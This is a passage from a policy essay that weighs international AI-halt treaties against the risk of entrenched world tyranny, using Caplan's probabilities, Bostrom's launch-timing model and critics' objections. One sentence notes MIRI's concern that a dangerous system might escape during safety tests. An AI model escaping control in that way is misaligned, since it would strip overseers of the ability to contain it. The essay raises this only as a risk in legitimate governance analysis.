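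Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years. They don't claim that this is likely. An enforcement body backed by the United States and China would have the political support this would require.

Under MIRI's halt, though, a dictator who captured the treaty would lack AI good enough to replace ministers and generals, so he would still depend on people, grow old and need an heir. A dictatorship that captured Plan A could last much longer, because the plan allows such AI. A dictator who had captured the halt could try to lift it for himself alone, but the danger would come when he tried, and other governments might still be able to stop him.

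### Putting a number on tyranny

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, but the conditional figures are useful here because they separate the effect of world government from everything else.

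Suppose a treaty made a single world government 10 percentage points more likely (an invented figure). On Caplan's numbers, this would add about 2.5 points of tyranny risk. If the treaty also cut extinction risk from 10% to 2%, it would easily be worth the added risk at *v* = 0, and would still be worth it at *v* = −1. It would not be worth it if *v* were below about −2.2. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction, but few people would rate it that far below extinction.

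His numbers could be too low for two reasons. He wrote before anyone could build capable AI officials, and he thinks centralisation can happen gradually, without people noticing. The European Union grew out of an economic community, and he imagines a world environmental agency slowly becoming a government. An AI agency that licensed chips, research and factories could develop in the same way. However, most AI treaty drafts leave about two hundred governments with their own armies, far from the single state in his 25% case.

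Caplan and Bostrom disagreed about what would happen without a treaty. In a 2006 paper that Caplan's chapter cites, Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications would stop any country from keeping a monopoly long enough to do so. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the best closed ones, which supports him. But a lead of a few months might still be decisive if AI systems could rapidly improve one another, as "AI 2027" described.

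Caplan directs his warning at people who unite the world against overblown dangers. He accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. Writing for Econlib (2008), he says that he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario, and that of all the catastrophes in the book only nuclear war gives him pause. He therefore disagrees with MIRI mainly about the size of p_c.

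### Those who fear world government more

The investor Peter Thiel expresses a similar worry in religious terms. He told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025 that people's default answer to existential risks is one-world government, and that an Antichrist could take over by talking about Armageddon all the time. He also expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did. Someone with both beliefs would see a strict AI treaty as adding a large risk to remove a small one. Thiel is therefore a strange choice for Guerreschi's list of people who might promote a treaty to Trump, unless the treaty clearly spreads power.

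Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, objected to that October's public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. He argued that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe without building one, so the ban would lead to an officially approved project that gave the governments running it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. The objection is fair, since MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting its halt include a single, globally monitored AI project. It applies much less to Plan A, which keeps several companies in several countries at the same level.

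The economist Robin Hanson mainly fears that a world authority would make mistakes. One of those mistakes could cause extinction, so his warning belongs on the extinction side of the calculation. If he is right, the treaty in the example might leave extinction risk at 4% instead of 2%, and it could then add only 6 points of tyranny risk at *v* = 0.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people can move away from a bad national government but couldn't leave a world government. Refugees have always relied on being able to leave, and a treaty need not prevent it. A global chip inspectorate would leave national borders and the differences between countries in place. But a treaty that obliged every country to hand over people accused of forbidden research would prevent those people from finding refuge abroad.

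Defenders of global governance reply that anarchy has risks too, as Hughes (2008) did in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* when a colleague remarked on the severe risks of government. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom's view that the case for global governance and surveillance is roughly as strong as the probability that the world needs them. On that view, he and his critics disagree about how likely the world is to need them.

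Others would accept global limits only if power stays dispersed. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as saying that nobody could use a nuclear arsenal to become dictator of the United States, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics. He thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible.

Guerreschi's "only if" makes dispersal a strict requirement. This would rule out a centralised treaty that cut extinction risk from 50% to 10% but added 10 points of tyranny risk. Even someone with *v* = −2 should accept that treaty, because the 40-point drop in extinction risk is more than three times the 10-point rise in tyranny risk. The requirement makes more sense during negotiations. Governments that know campaigners will settle for a centralised treaty have little reason to offer anything better, and drafters tend to overrate their own safeguards.

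### What waiting costs

If a treaty postpones the good future, that future is worth a little less. Call the loss *d*, as a fraction of the good future's value. The treaty is then better when

p_c − q_c > (1 − v)(q_t − p_t) + d(1 − q_c − q_t).

This example again assumes that the treaty cuts extinction risk from 10% to 2%, with *v* at 0 and a 5% risk of tyranny without the treaty. If delay loses nothing, the treaty can add up to 8 percentage points of tyranny risk and still be worth having. That limit falls to about 7 points if delay reduces the value of a good future by 1%, and to 3.5 points if the reduction is 5%. If the reduction is more than 8.6%, the treaty is not worth having even if it adds no tyranny risk.

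The size of *d* depends on whose interests we count. If we care equally about every generation over millions of years, a decade's delay matters very little. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, or 62 million a year, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

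In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 unless *x* is above 97%. So if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, existing people gain from accepting almost any risk.

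A treaty usually offers a third option of launching later, when it is safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. The table applies his formula to several cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | 10% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | Stop waiting when the risk reaches |
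|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |

If extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points. About half as many people, 2.5%, die because of the delay, so waiting is better. If the risk starts at 10%, a year's wait lowers it by only 1 point, which is less than the 2.5% who still die.

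Even for people alive now, Bostrom's calculation supports a halt of about nine years, but not a long one, if the risk is 50% and safety research is fairly productive. In the same case, launching at once gives each person an expected 700 years of life, the best delay gives 910, and a thirty-year halt gives 668. Bostrom also tries versions in which people discount the future, dislike risk or expect a better life after superintelligence. These change the best launch date, but a long wait is still rarely best.

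The model understates how long waiting is worthwhile because it treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a one-in-40 chance of dying this year. The actual figure is about one in 130, based on 62 million deaths a year, because most deaths come late in life. With that death rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, waiting another year is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 6%, instead of 19%. The threshold would rise as today's population aged.

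At the actual rate, a ten-year delay would deprive existing people of roughly 8% of the good future. In the worked example, the treaty could then add only about half a percentage point of tyranny risk before it stopped being worthwhile. So if a treaty took ten years to cut extinction risk from 10% to 2%, and superintelligence would end ageing at once, the treaty would be close to worthless for people alive today. Cutting the risk from 50% to 10% would still be well worth the same delay.

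In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today, which is out of character for someone whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Counting future people greatly changes the best time to launch superintelligence. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year (an invented figure), and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then about 38 years away, when the AI risk is down to 1%. In the post accompanying his paper, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out an analysis from this impersonal perspective and that other factors would matter for an overall verdict.

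That calculation also shows why even a treaty that allows a long delay should eventually end. Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics, collapsing fertility and failing politics among the dangers that grow while AI is delayed. Over the next five years he worries far more about AI, but he thinks these other dangers will eventually become the greater concern, after decades rather than centuries.

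The timing of the delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the weeks and months after a dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He would therefore hurry to that point and pause there. This is closer to Plan A's pause at expert level than to MIRI's halt, though Bostrom's pause would last months or a few years. MIRI would answer that the system might escape during the tests.

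Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, including a control apparatus that drifts towards totalitarianism and a temporary ban that never ends. A ban could become permanent without anyone planning it. If the people in charge are always too young and healthy to feel much urgency, each generation of leaders will prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks an international ban is especially prone to this, because development would not continue in any country. He is more comfortable with an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

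### What the arithmetic leaves out

The probabilities of extinction and tyranny are linked, because both depend on whether people can control superintelligence. To use invented numbers, someone might estimate a 2% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of tyranny if people can control it, and a 60% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of tyranny if they can't. Critics of a treaty sometimes combine the 2% with the 5%, even though the two figures rest on incompatible assumptions. Supporters can make the opposite mistake and combine the 60% with the 30%.

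The two risks are also linked because avoiding either one depends on competent government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that success at different AI challenges will go together, since better collective reasoning would help with all of them. Governments that could run a fair inspection system could probably also keep it from being captured. A badly run treaty could fail to stop superintelligence and still create a police state, which would be worse than either failure alone.

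Treating every tyranny as permanent exaggerates the harm a treaty might do. If half of the tyrannies that a treaty might cause eventually collapsed, and the future after such a collapse scored 0.9, the average score of a tyranny would rise from 0 to 0.45. The treaty in the first example could then add more than 14 points of tyranny risk instead of 8. But a later collapse would not help people who spent their whole lives under the regime, so anyone who counts only those alive today should treat a tyranny of eighty years as permanent.

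An average also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. In Bostrom's basic model, with risk falling by 10% a year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year gains from launching superintelligence this year if the risk is below about 32%. A 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so on life expectancy alone she gains nothing by launching this year while any risk remains. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date than the comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner. Tyranny also affects people unequally, and a regime that treated nine-tenths of people well and enslaved the rest might get a respectable average score.

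Bostrom notes that the extinction risk in his model could also represent the share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone therefore scores the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, which suggests that something besides expected years of life matters.

Many people would say that this weighing leaves out rights. On this view, a government may not imprison an innocent researcher even if doing so makes everyone slightly safer, and a company may not risk the lives of eight billion people who never agreed to it, whatever cures it promises. Rights can't forbid every risk of tyranny or death, because each available choice carries some of both, but they can forbid particular means. Scher and colleagues apply such a limit when they say it would be wrong to monitor home computers,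 even though doing so would make their ban more effective. A treaty could likewise ban secret trials and searches of private homes without a judge's warrant, though it would catch fewer cheats as a result.
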